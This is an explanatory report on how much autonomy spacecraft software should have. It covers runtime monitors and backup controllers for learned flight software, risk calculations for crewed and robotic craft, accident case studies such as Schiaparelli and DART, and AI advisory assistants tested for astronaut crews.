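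Under the learned controller, the robot drifted sideways more than under its standard one, in simulation and on the test table, but stayed within the permitted error. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that on the station the robot stopped short of its half-metre target when leaving the dock, also within the margin. The learned controller was adequate but less precise than the one it replaced, as the ground tests had suggested.

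### Handing control to a simpler program

A runtime monitor checks a program's commands or their effects during flight and intervenes if they would cross a limit. In an arrangement called Simplex, the monitor passes control to a simpler program that engineers have already verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simpler program only has to keep the system safe and need not do everything the learned one can.

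Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, describe monitors for a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another craft. The permitted speed, in metres a second, falls with the distance *r*, in metres:

maximum speed = 0.2 + 0.0041*r*

Suppose that the spacecraft is 100 metres away and closing at 0.58 metres a second, and that a network commands a full newton of thrust towards the target. Ignoring the small effects of orbital motion, the monitor would proceed as follows:

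1. It predicts the result one second ahead. One newton accelerates 12 kilograms by 0.083 metres per second squared, so the speed would reach 0.66 metres a second at a distance of about 99.4 metres.
2. It calculates the limit at that distance, which is 0.61 metres a second.
3. It blocks the command, because the predicted speed is too high.
4. It gives control to the backup program, which can put the craft on a parking orbit around the target that needs no further fuel.

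Another type of monitor changes the command as little as possible. Here it would allow about a third of a newton, and the approach would continue just below the limit.

Engineers can verify this monitor without understanding how the network chose its command, but they must show that the spacecraft can always obey the speed limit. At 0.6 metres per second, the spacecraft must slow by about 0.0025 metres per second every second to keep within the falling limit, and its thruster can slow it by 0.083. Braking is harder at greater distances, where the spacecraft may be moving much faster, so Dunlap and colleagues also derive the thrust needed in the worst case.

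A monitor restores some of the traceability that a network lacks, because its limits can come directly from written requirements. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) turns European Space Agency guidelines for close approaches into filters for a robot that catches a tumbling satellite. Separate filters for the robot's path, attitude and arm enforce limits such as a cone-shaped approach corridor. So far the filters have worked in simulations with various tumbling rates.

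The Astrobee test showed a monitor working in space. On 27 May 2025, the learned controller attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first attempt to dock, the robot's position error crossed a preset threshold, so the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked even though contact with the ground dropped out.

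Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect that the station's motion disturbed the robot's estimate of its position. The standard controller depends on the same estimate, so a larger error might have caused the network, the monitor and the backup to fail together.

A monitor also needs a safe state to fall back on. On InnoCube, a "safety cage" would have switched off the active controller if the satellite had turned too fast or its wheels had exceeded their limits. The satellite could have tumbled harmlessly because it has solar panels on all its long sides. Switching off the controls during a landing or a critical engine burn would be far more dangerous. ECSS's machine-learning handbook recommends this type of safety cage, but InnoCube's never had to act during the network's tests, so they provide little evidence of how well it works.

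*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of US Air Force research, describes ordinary safe mode as a rudimentary form of the same idea. Newer monitors are designed to keep the planned work going. They have to intervene early enough to prevent harm, but a cautious limit can also block safe manoeuvres.

Hard limits cover only the dangers that engineers thought of, so Hobbs and colleagues combine them with a watchdog, a statistical model that uses signals from inside the network to predict whether the network will meet its goals. When they applied the watchdog to data from their satellite, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, when it turned to avoid the Sun.

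A warning of almost six minutes could be valuable, but a single success doesn't show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms or miss a failure. The team also fitted it to simulated data, so it could reproduce errors in the simulator. Hobbs and colleagues have left the performance of their hard limits to a later paper.

### The objection that all software can fail

Supporters of learned software can fairly reply that hand-written code doesn't come with a guarantee either. NASA's human-rating standard requires protection against hazardous software because such a guarantee is so hard to give. Remote Agent was entirely hand-written, yet extensive testing on the ground missed its deadlock. The 3/*n* bound is also the same for hand-written and learned programs.

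Nuclear engineers have reached a similar view of conventional digital controls. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering and operations, cites operating experience in which the main concern about common-cause failure was a software fault shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use systems of different design, much as Orion does with its backup computer.

This objection defeats the claim that engineers have proved hand-written flight software safe, but it is weaker as an argument that learned software is equally easy to trust. Engineers could trace the Remote Agent failure to a specific error, but if a network makes a bad turn, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Engineers can record the inputs and retrain the network, but they then have to check that the correction has not created a new fault elsewhere. The cell-by-cell repairs of Kresse and colleagues would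 reduce this disadvantage, but only for controllers of that special type.

Hand-written code also loses its advantage if people can't follow it. A network with 192 hidden units that turns one satellite within fixed limits may be easier to check than a hand-written planner with thousands of interacting rules. An agency that requires a monitor for the network would have good reason to require one for the planner too.

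## Whether the reasons for the division hold

The difficulty of verification is one of four reasons for giving crewed ships narrower software than robotic explorers. No agency publishes the four as a single argument, so this version is a reconstruction from NASA's rules and from the way engineers design each kind of craft:

1. A wrong action on a crewed ship can kill people, while a wrong action on a robot costs money and science.
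2. A robot can often stop and wait for instructions, while a crewed ship often can't.
3. Radio delay makes a robot without judgement waste much of its mission, while a crew brings judgement with it.
4. Software with wide discretion is harder to verify.

Therefore crewed ships should use bounded autonomy, and robots may use more machine judgement.

If a ship has only seconds to respond, a computer may be the only thing fast enough, which is a reason for more automation. The same time pressure is a reason to limit the software's autonomy when the software is hard to verify, because nobody will have time to correct a mistake that testing missed. A crew's judgement may make a clever program less useful, but it doesn't make the program dangerous. The case against machine judgement on crewed ships therefore rests mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to rule one out.

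### Weighing a mistake against a delay

Suppose that software can act now or wait for a person to decide. Let *p* be the probability that the software chooses wrongly, *C* the cost of a wrong choice and *G* the gain from not waiting. It should act if

*pC* < *G*

The left side resembles the definition of risk in NASA's human-rating standard, which combines the probability of an undesired event with the size of its consequences. The inequality assumes that the person would choose correctly. If the person would choose wrongly with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*C* < *G*. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the person, it should then act even when waiting does no harm.

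The numbers in the following examples are invented for illustration. In the first, a rover reaches a new place, and its software could choose which rock to measure. Waiting for scientists to choose would take half a day, so *G* is 0.5 days. A bad choice would waste that half day and another quarter of a day's power and instrument time, so *C* is 0.75 days. If the software chooses badly one time in ten, *pC* is 0.075 days, far less than the gain. The expected loss equals the gain when *p* = *G*/*C* = 0.67, so the software could be wrong almost two times in three and still be worth using.

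Suppose that a crewed ship is due to make a small course correction. The software could start the burn at once or wait an hour for the crew to check it. The risks of waiting and of acting at once can both be measured as a chance of losing the crew, which avoids putting a price on their lives. Suppose that the delay adds one chance in a million, and that a wrong burn would kill the crew one time in a hundred because they could usually correct it. If the software is wrong one time in a thousand, the risk from acting at once, *pC*, is one in 100,000. That is ten times the risk added by the delay, so the software should wait.

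The answer is the opposite for a launch abort on the same ship. Suppose one alarm in ten is false and an unnecessary abort would kill the crew one time in 50. If the alarm is real, waiting for a person would add 50 percentage points to the crew's chance of dying.

| Decision | *p* | *C* | *pC* | *G* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover chooses a rock | 0.1 | 0.75 days | 0.075 days | 0.5 days | Act |
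| Crewed ship starts a routine correction | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | Wait |
| Crewed ship aborts a launch | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.45 | Act |

The gain from the abort is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because only nine in ten alarms are real. This is so much larger than the risk that the abort would still be justified if the software were much less reliable.

This comparison determines whether software should act without asking, but not how many choices it should have. For that, engineers need to compare a program with wide discretion, *w*, and a narrow one, *n*. If *V* is the value of each program's work when it chooses correctly, wide discretion is worthwhile when its extra risk is smaller than its extra value:

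(*p*_w − *p*_n)*C* < *V*_w − *V*_n

Giving software discretion over a burn is usually of little value, because engineers can work out in advance nearly every action worth taking. Software for an emergency burn may therefore need full authority to act but very little discretion over what to do. Discretion is more valuable when a rover chooses a rock, because engineers can't list the rocks at a site nobody has seen.

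Engineers rarely know *p* well enough to settle a close case this way. NASA requires crewed systems to meet probabilistic safety criteria, such as a limit on the chance of losing the crew, but it warns that the calculations behind them depend on assumptions and can't show by themselves that a system is safe.

### Lives, money and people nearby

A robot's failure can also be expensive. NASA's Perseverance mission cost about $2.7 billion, and Europa Clipper cost about $5 billion. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they evaluate safety measures. On that basis, preventing the deaths of four astronauts would be worth about $50 million, and Perseverance would deserve some 50 times as much caution.

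The comparison misuses the $13 million figure, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk spread over a large population, by applying it to four particular people whom an agency has undertaken to bring home. It also leaves out the loss of the ship and the delay to later flights. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, so an accident that killed the crew could also destroy hardware worth as much as a flagship probe. After each of its two fatal accidents, the Space Shuttle did not fly for more than two years.

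A mistake on a crewed ship can therefore be worse by any reasonable measure, but the difference in cost between a crewed ship and a flagship probe is fairly small. The difference between a flagship and a cheap technology demonstrator is much larger, although both are robotic. If the cost of a spacecraft is a reason to limit its autonomy, a flagship's software should also have limited discretion over functions that could destroy the craft.

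Who is nearby also matters. On 25 June 1997, an uncrewed Russian cargo ship, Progress M-34, hit the space station Mir, which had three people aboard. Progress ships normally docked with an automatic radar system called Kurs. Russia wanted to see whether it could stop buying this expensive system from Ukraine, so Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, steered the cargo ship by remote control from inside the station. He had a television picture from the Progress, but no radar readings of its distance or speed, and Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates searched for the ship through the windows and saw it too late to prevent the collision.

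The Progress punctured one of Mir's modules, and air began to leak out. The crew removed the cables that ran through the hatchway and sealed the module off. They saved the station, though it lost much of its electrical power.

Nobody was aboard the Progress, but its collision could have killed three people. The relevant test is therefore whether an error could harm anyone, including people outside the vehicle. NASA's rules account for this by giving crews authority over uncrewed craft that approach them.

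The collision is also evidence against relying on a crew's judgement, since the onboard software mainly carried out Tsibliyev's commands and the automatic system that might have prevented the accident was not in use. But he had too little information to judge the approach well, so the accident is stronger evidence against the way Russia set up the test than against pilots in general. The crew's response to the leak shows the value of having people who can improvise.

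### When a robot can't stop

A rover can usually stop when its software is uncertain, but a robot in flight may have no safe place to stop. People on Earth planned the flights of Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance and last flew on 18 January 2024. In the air, its software kept it stable and estimated its motion by tracking features on the ground with a camera.

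Ingenuity's last flight was a short vertical hop to help the team locate the helicopter. The smooth sand ripples below gave its software little to track. Investigators from JPL and the company AeroVironment concluded that navigation errors probably made the helicopter touch down with too much sideways speed. It hit the slope of a ripple, tilted rapidly and broke its rotor blades.

Perseverance also reached ground with too few features later that year, but it could end its drives and wait for planners to change its instructions. Ingenuity had to land using whatever navigation estimate it had. Its loss weakens the claim that robots can wait, but supports the claim that their failures are less serious than those of crewed spacecraft. Nobody was in danger, and the helicopter had completed 72 flights, though NASA had planned no more than five.

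Landing on Mars leaves even less room for a pause. Schiaparelli, a European probe built to demonstrate a Mars landing, crashed on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, traces the failure through a chain of calculations:

1. When the parachute opened, the probe swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure.
2. The software assumed that the probe was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. This produced an error of about 165 degrees in the probe's estimated attitude, as if it were almost upside down.
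3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software used the wrong attitude to convert this distance into an altitude. The result was negative, which would put the probe underground.
4. The radar and motion data disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then accepted the radar data because it could not land without them, but it did not question the attitude.
5. The negative altitude led the software to release the parachute and then switch off the thrusters.

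In simplified form, the software calculated altitude as

*h* = *d* cos *θ*

where *d* is the distance that the radar measures and *θ* is the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

The software decided when to switch off the thrusters from the probe's energy, which for each kilogram is

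*E* = *v*²/2 + *gh*

Here *v* is the speed and *g* is gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars. With *h* at −3,600 metres, the second term is about −13,300 joules. At 100 metres a second, the first term would add only 5,000 joules, leaving the total far below the limit for switching off the engines. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The probe then fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

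Controllers could not have saved the probe, because it crashed about two minutes after its parachute opened, and a radio signal takes longer than that to travel from Mars to Earth. People had made the important mistakes earlier, including inadequate modelling of how the parachute would move the probe.

Schiaparelli's software had a narrow task but no check for an impossible altitude, so it lacked part of what makes autonomy bounded. A check alone would not have been enough, because the software would still have needed another way to estimate altitude. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought the probe could still have landed safely with other checks in place.

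Entering orbit can leave just as little room for error. In December 2010, Japan's Akatsuki probe began a planned 12-minute burn to enter orbit around Venus, but a fault in the propulsion system made it turn off course, and the onboard software stopped the engine after less than three minutes. This prevented an uncontrolled burn, but Akatsuki flew past the planet. It had to circle the Sun for five years before a second attempt, using its smaller thrusters, succeeded. For a burn like this, a robotic spacecraft's software has much the same narrow role as Orion's.

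### When a crewed ship can wait

Crewed ships can sometimes wait for engineers on the ground too. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, on its first flight with a crew. Several of its thrusters failed on the way, so NASA left it docked while engineers studied flight data and tested thrusters on the ground. NASA had planned a mission of 8 to 14 days but extended it to 93, then brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX ship in March 2025.

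The wait was worthwhile, because a thruster in the crew module failed during the return and left no spare for one direction of control. According to NASA's investigators, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. People could make this choice slowly because the station provided air, power and shelter, but a decision during the descent could not have waited.

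A spacecraft that can't wait may still have a simpler way to finish its task. When a system failed on a Soyuz bringing a station crew home in 2003, the capsule switched to an unsteered ballistic descent. It landed short of its target, and rescuers had no accurate position for it, so the crew had to look after themselves until help arrived. But they survived, because the ballistic descent required much less of the capsule than the normal one.

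A docked capsule may be able to wait for months, while a robotic lander has seconds. How long a spacecraft can wait therefore depends at least as much on the phase of flight and the available shelter as on whether people are aboard.

### What crews add and what they get wrong

The value of a robot's judgement depends partly on its distance from Earth. On Mars, Perseverance has benefited greatly from choosing its own paths. A controller can command a robot in Earth orbit within seconds when the two are in contact, so letting the robot decide saves little time there. Automating a fast or tedious manoeuvre may still make sense, but that doesn't justify giving the software wide discretion.

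Starliner's approach to the station in 2024 is good evidence of what people can add. Its fault-detection software had rules for shutting off a thruster that seemed to have failed, and it applied them to five thrusters. Together, the shutdowns temporarily left the capsule without full control of its movement and rotation. It could not move forward to dock, and it had less control of pitch and yaw.

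Troubleshooting during the flight recovered four of the five thrusters, according to the investigators quoted in SpaceQ (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, praised the controllers and crew in a letter quoted in NASASpaceflight (2026), writing that "Flight rules were appropriately challenged". The investigators thought that backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts at greater risk. Software that strictly followed the existing rules might have backed away or returned immediately.

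The crew's manual flying was less decisive than their part in the troubleshooting. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reports that they flew the capsule by hand for about an hour that day, but the final docking was automatic. The docking had to be accurate to within five degrees in attitude and about four inches (10 centimetres) in position. The commander, Butch Wilmore, praised the handling even with five thrusters off, though the source for his praise is the capsule's manufacturer. Controllers on Earth also took part in the recovery, so the flight doesn't show how well the astronauts would have managed alone.

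Human judgement also helped cause the emergency. Tests before Starliner's first flight in 2019 showed that its thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and some failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the underlying problem. The investigators also described schedule pressure and tired decision-makers after more than 30 planned launch attempts. Putting a person in charge does not protect a mission if that person has poor information or strong reasons to continue.

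Leaving out useful automation can lead to deaths. In October 2014, the co-pilot of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo unlocked its movable tail too early on a test flight, at about 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of 1.4. Aerodynamic forces moved the tail and the vehicle broke up, killing him and badly injuring the pilot. US accident investigators faulted the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to protect the vehicle against a single human error. A simple automatic lock linked to speed could have prevented the accident and would have required no judgement.

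But engineers can't solve the problem by guarding against every human mistake. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 presentation, reports that NASA's 2003 rules required protection against any two human errors, including failures to act. NASA's astronaut office objected that some of the protections this approach had produced on the space station did little for safety. Extra protection also made systems more complicated and created opportunities for other mistakes. By 2008, NASA had reduced the minimum to protection against one accidental action, with more where analysis showed a need.

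The presentation also notes that crews could steer every US rocket developed for human flight, from the Saturns to the Shuttle, but never did so during a launch. This suggests that crews contribute more during ascent by deciding whether to continue than by flying better than the computer, just as the most valuable human decision on Starliner was to question a rule. Manual steering can still be valuable as a backup, even if crews rarely use it.

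### Narrow software also fails

Engineers have good reason to think software with wide discretion is harder to verify, but narrow software can also fail badly. In April 2005, NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART, unrelated to the asteroid mission of the same name). It was supposed to approach an old satellite in Earth orbit and manoeuvre around it without help, but it hit the satellite less than 11 hours after launch.

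According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART's problems began when its estimate of its position differed too much from its measurements. The software discarded the estimate and started again with data from a GPS receiver, whose velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. The new estimate then drifted until the software reset it again. The resets recurred about every three minutes, and DART wasted fuel on unnecessary corrections.

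The developers knew about the receiver's error but had never installed the fix, and their simulator modelled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect. Under the requirements, the navigation software was supposed to tolerate an error of 2 metres a second, more than three times the actual one. A late change, which the team did not test properly, had also made the software give too much weight to its own estimate. Investigators later found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle.

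DART was supposed to switch to a more accurate distance sensor after entering an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres behind the satellite, but it missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It could still measure the satellite's direction, so it steered accurately towards the satellite without knowing how far away it was. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

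DART's collision-avoidance software started 83 seconds before the spacecraft hit the satellite. If DART was already moving at its impact speed, it was about 125 metres away at that point. The avoidance software failed because it used the same faulty position estimate as the guidance software.

Controllers saw that DART was using too much fuel, but they could do nothing because its designers had given it no way to receive commands. The designers thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy, though the craft was close enough to Earth for people to supervise it. The collision did little damage to either craft, but the $110 million mission met none of its 14 objectives for close manoeuvres.

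DART's failure can be used to argue both for and against giving onboard software more discretion. Investigators criticised its software, whose design was inherited from a rocket, for following a timed sequence of fixed commands that could not adapt to unexpected inputs. Wider discretion might have let it try another approach after missing the sphere, but a planner using the same false position could also have chosen badly. Independent distance measurements and a way for controllers to stop the approach would have been more direct remedies.

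Starliner's first flight, an uncrewed one in December 2019, failed to reach the station because of an even simpler error. The capsule copied the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, before the rocket had set its clock for launch, so after separation its software followed the wrong part of the mission schedule. NASASpaceflight reports that the clock error prevented the guidance software from timing the burn to enter orbit, and led to excessive thruster firings and heavy propellant use.

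Interference on the radio link made it harder for controllers to intervene. Engineers then checked the rest of the software and found a second error, in the sequence for separating the crew module from the service module before landing. They corrected it during the flight. A joint review by NASA and Boeing later listed 61 actions to address the two software errors.

Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, argued that astronauts aboard could have taken over and perhaps reached the station. That is plausible, since a crew would have known they had only just left the rocket. But NASA had not tested it, and Bridenstine had an interest in defending the programme. The engineers who found the second error provide stronger evidence, because they noticed a danger that the onboard software could not detect.

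None of the software in these six accidents and failures had wide discretion, and none had learned its rules from data. These cases undermine the idea that a narrow task makes software safe by itself. They don't show that machine judgement is safer, because they are not a random sample. Agencies have also rarely let software with wide discretion or learned rules control a docking, landing or major burn, so there is no useful failure rate to compare.

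The cost of a mistake also determines how much verification matters. Combining the 3/*n* bound with *pC* < *G* gives the approximate number of clean trials that engineers would need:

*n* > 3*C*/*G*

With the invented figures above, the routine burn needs 30,000 trials without a failure, while choosing a rock needs only three by the exact equation. A program that is hard to verify may therefore still be good enough to choose rocks, if its mistakes can't endanger the rover.

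### Drawing the line by function

The four reasons support the division better if they are applied to individual functions rather than whole vehicles. For each function, engineers can ask first whether someone has time to check a decision, and then whether they know the useful actions in advance.

| | Engineers can list the useful actions | Engineers can't list them |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to check | People can approve the action, as with a routine crewed burn | People can decide, or software can choose if its mistakes are cheap, as with a rover's first rock |
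| There is no time to check | Bounded autonomy with full authority, as in a launch abort or entry into orbit | The hardest case, as in a landing on unfamiliar ground |

In the hardest case, software must make a judgement when a mistake would be most difficult to correct. Engineers often respond by making part of that judgement in advance. Before Perseverance landed in 2021, they used pictures from orbit to prepare a map of hazards. During the descent, the spacecraft compared its own pictures with an onboard map to find its position, then used a fixed method to choose the exact landing spot, the safest it could reach on ground that people had already assessed. A similar method could suit a crewed lander, as long as the crew could also detect and respond to a mistake in the map.

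NASA has made different choices about backup flight software for two parts of one crewed system. In the 2000s, it planned to launch Orion on a rocket called Ares. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* describes a study of whether each needed separate backup software. The engineers decided that Ares did not, because its flight was short and they considered the risk from its code low enough, but that Orion did for phases such as entry and some burns. The same astronauts would have depended on both, so the presence of a crew alone did not determine whether backup software was needed.

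Orion's backup was meant to get the crew through a crisis, not to reproduce everything the main software did. The engineers also planned manual ways to keep the crew breathing, communicate, and control essential power without a computer. These choices fit the comparison between risk and gain, because a few reliable actions are worth more in an emergency than a wide range of sophisticated ones.

Agencies still have good reason to start with bounded autonomy on crewed ships and require a justification for anything wider. Many functions on these ships can affect someone's survival, and the crew can often make decisions that would fall to software or to people on Earth if the ship were robotic. But these reasons don't justify the same caution for every program aboard. Software that sorts an astronaut's photographs could have considerable discretion, because a bad choice would waste only a little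 time.

Before giving a program wide discretion, engineers would have to confirm that its mistakes would be harmless. A photo-sorting program could become dangerous if it used memory that the navigation software needed, or delayed an alarm. A rover's target-selection program could threaten the mission if it drained the battery or moved the arm into a rock. The case for wide discretion depends on keeping the program separate from functions that can't tolerate its errors, and engineers can often verify that separation more easily than the program's choices.

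## AI assistants and autonomy for crews far from Earth

The simplest way to keep a program's mistakes away from a ship's controls is to limit the program to giving advice, which an astronaut then decides whether to follow. Orion doesn't use learned software to navigate or fire its engines, but crews on two space stations have already tried assistants built on it. A crew on the way to Mars will need more of this help because Earth will be too far away to answer quickly. The delay will also make it harder for the crew to check what an assistant tells them.

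### Assistants that answer questions

Wukong AI reached China's Tiangong space station on a cargo ship on 15 July 2025. It is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce written answers. China Daily (2025) reports that its developers started with a Chinese open-source model and added a knowledge base for crewed spaceflight. According to China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong*, it is a question-and-answer system with its own computing hardware. Separate hardware makes the model less likely to take memory or processing time from the programs that run the station.

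The crew used Wukong around a spacewalk that August. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the model gave them links and instructions that helped them organise their work. This was advice, and none of these accounts describes the model operating any equipment. China does not appear to have published figures on how often the model's answers were right.

On the International Space Station in 2018, a floating, ball-shaped assistant called CIMON answered spoken questions from the German astronaut Alexander Gerst, but it relied on IBM's computers on Earth. Mezha reports that the companies HPE and Booz Allen later installed Space Llama, a version of a Meta language model, in orbit to work with technical documents. Of the two arrangements, only Space Llama's would suit a crew near Mars, because a model stored on board keeps working when the radio fails.

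Language models can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the value of their advice depends on how easily an astronaut can check it. If the crew ask which page of a manual covers a pump, they can check the answer by opening the manual, but if they have only two minutes to close a valve and ask which one, they may have to trust the answer.

### Medical advice without a doctor on call

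Astronauts on the International Space Station can consult a doctor almost instantly, get new medicine every few weeks and return to Earth within hours (Jacobs, *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*). A crew on the way to Mars will have none of these options.

NASA and Google have built a trial version of a medical assistant for crews far from Earth, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. It is meant to help the crew member responsible for medical care, or a flight surgeon, diagnose a patient and choose a treatment (Kelly, 2025, *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*). The assistant was trained on spaceflight literature, and users can describe symptoms in text or speech and give it pictures.

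The first trials covered an ankle injury, ear pain and pain in the side, and three physicians assessed the results, according to The American Bazaar. They used a framework that medical schools use to examine students. CIOTechOutlook's *NASA, Google Build AI Medical Assistant for Deep-Space Missions* gives a score of 88 percent for the ankle injury. This is encouraging, but three complaints are too few to show how often the assistant would miss a dangerous illness. Even if it had handled three independent cases perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

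The Jerusalem Post reports that the trial version also ran on Google's cloud service. A flight version would have to fit on the ship's computers, and if engineers made the model smaller, they would need to test it again.

### An assistant for life support

Researchers at Texas A&M University developed the AI assistant Daphne-AT with NASA funding to help crews deal with faults in life support. It reads live measurements of oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants, and compares them with their normal ranges. According to Texas A&M University, if a value leaves its range, Daphne-AT alerts the crew, suggests likely causes and finds a procedure. The crew have to decide what to do.

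Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) describe a laboratory test in which 12 people each tried to detect, diagnose and fix five faults with the assistant and five without it, in two equivalent sessions. The researchers recorded how many faults people fixed and how long they took, and studied their mental workload and awareness of the situation. Because each person worked both with and without the assistant, differences in skill between participants affect the comparison less. Josan (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, concluded that the assistant would be a valuable tool, especially for urgent tasks that affect safety.

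That conclusion comes from the developers, and a small test with known faults can mainly show how much good advice helps. To measure the danger of bad advice, experimenters would have to deliberately give participants some wrong diagnoses and count how many they followed. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) studies whether people trust the assistant, but high trust is desirable only if the assistant is reliable.

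| Assistant | Where people have tried it | What it reads | What it suggests | What it commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong AI | Tiangong | Questions and a spaceflight knowledge base | Answers, links and instructions | Nothing reported |
| Space Llama | International Space Station | Technical documents | Information from those documents | Nothing reported |
| Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant | On Earth | Symptoms in text, speech or pictures | Diagnoses and treatments | Nothing; a person treats the patient |
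| Daphne-AT | Laboratory and simulated spacecraft | Live life-support data | Alerts, likely causes and procedures | Nothing; the crew carry out the procedure |

### Robots inside the station

The Astrobee robots on the International Space Station act on the output of learned software by moving through the cabin. Two experiments in 2025 gave a neural network different amounts of control over one of the robots.

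In February, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, used a network only to suggest a path. A conventional program, the solver, then looked for the forces and torques *u* that would take the robot to its goal with the least effort:

minimise Σ *u*ₜᵀ*Ru*ₜ

The sum covers every time step *t*, and *R* sets how much each kind of effort counts. The path must also obey the laws of motion, stay below speed limits and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Rotation and obstacles make this problem hard to solve in one pass, so the solver starts with a guess, solves a simplified version of the problem near that guess, and uses the result as its next guess. It adds a penalty for each broken limit and increases the penalty if the path still breaks one. If the penalty reaches a maximum, the solver reports failure.

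Normally the first guess is a straight line. The network, trained on about 13,000 paths that the solver computed in simulation, is meant to supply a better one. With a bad guess, the solver takes longer but still applies the limits. Researchers have used the same principle to rank a rover's candidate paths before a hand-written check.

| Type of movement | Time with a straight-line guess | Time with the network's guess |
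|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 8.3 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Movement with rotation | 2.6 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Around obstacles like those in training | 14.3 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Around unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

The network halved the time for familiar obstacles but did not help with unfamiliar ones. In most of those cases, its first guess broke a limit, for example by going through the obstacle, and the solver had to correct it.

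Banerjee and colleagues write that both starting points led to the same final path, but their averages don't fully support this. With familiar obstacles, the effort score averaged 0.39 when the solver started from the network's guess and 0.57 when it started from a straight line. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network's guess led to slightly more effort. The network may therefore affect which permitted path the solver finds, as well as how quickly it finds one.

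In the May experiment by Chapin and colleagues, the network replaced the robot's standard controller and calculated the forces and torques. Engineers had to rely on a monitor and a backup to handle a bad command. In the February experiment, the solver checked the whole path before the robot moved.

Chapin and colleagues want learned control because planning by hand is slow. They report that preparing and verifying one movement of a satellite-servicing robot's arm can take an operator hours or days, while training a new network takes minutes or hours. If engineers then had to spend weeks verifying the network, most of that advantage would disappear.

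Banerjee's team had trouble with Astrobee's positioning system, which was not a learned component. Astrobee finds its position by recognising features in a map of the station, and the team found that it could drift in areas with few features even when the planned path was good. They chose areas with more features, reduced rotation and prepared to abort a movement and steer by remote control.

Several limits made a wrong move tolerable in these tests. The robot is small and slow, and it pushes itself with fans instead of burning propellant. If a 10-kilogram robot hits a wall at half a metre a second, the collision involves

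½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 joules

This is about the energy of a one-litre bottle of water falling 13 centimetres. In the February tests, the obstacles existed only in software, and ground operators stood by for the full four hours. The crew spent 35 minutes setting up and packing away. A robot carrying a heavy pump or opening a valve would need stricter limits, even with the same software.

### A life-support fault on the way to Mars

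Suppose that the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air stops working on a ship near Mars. A crew of *N* people, each breathing out a mass *m* of carbon dioxide per hour, raises its pressure in the cabin by

*NmRT*/(*MV*) per hour

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature, *M* is the mass of one mole of carbon dioxide and *V* is the volume of air. Four people produce roughly 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, which raises its pressure by about 93 pascals an hour in a cabin of 100 cubic metres at 22 degrees Celsius. If, for illustration, the alarm sounds at 400 pascals and the crew must stop the rise before it reaches 1,000 pascals, about 1 percent of normal air pressure, they have about six and a half hours to do so. In a small lander with 20 cubic metres of air, they have 78 minutes.

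A reply from Earth can take up to 44 minutes, not counting the time people need to think. The crew of the large ship could exchange several messages with Earth before the limit, while the crew of the lander could expect one reply at most. At the longest delay, a reply is based on measurements at least 44 minutes old, and the wait doubles if controllers first have to ask what the crew can see. People on Earth could give no useful help with a fire or a fast leak.

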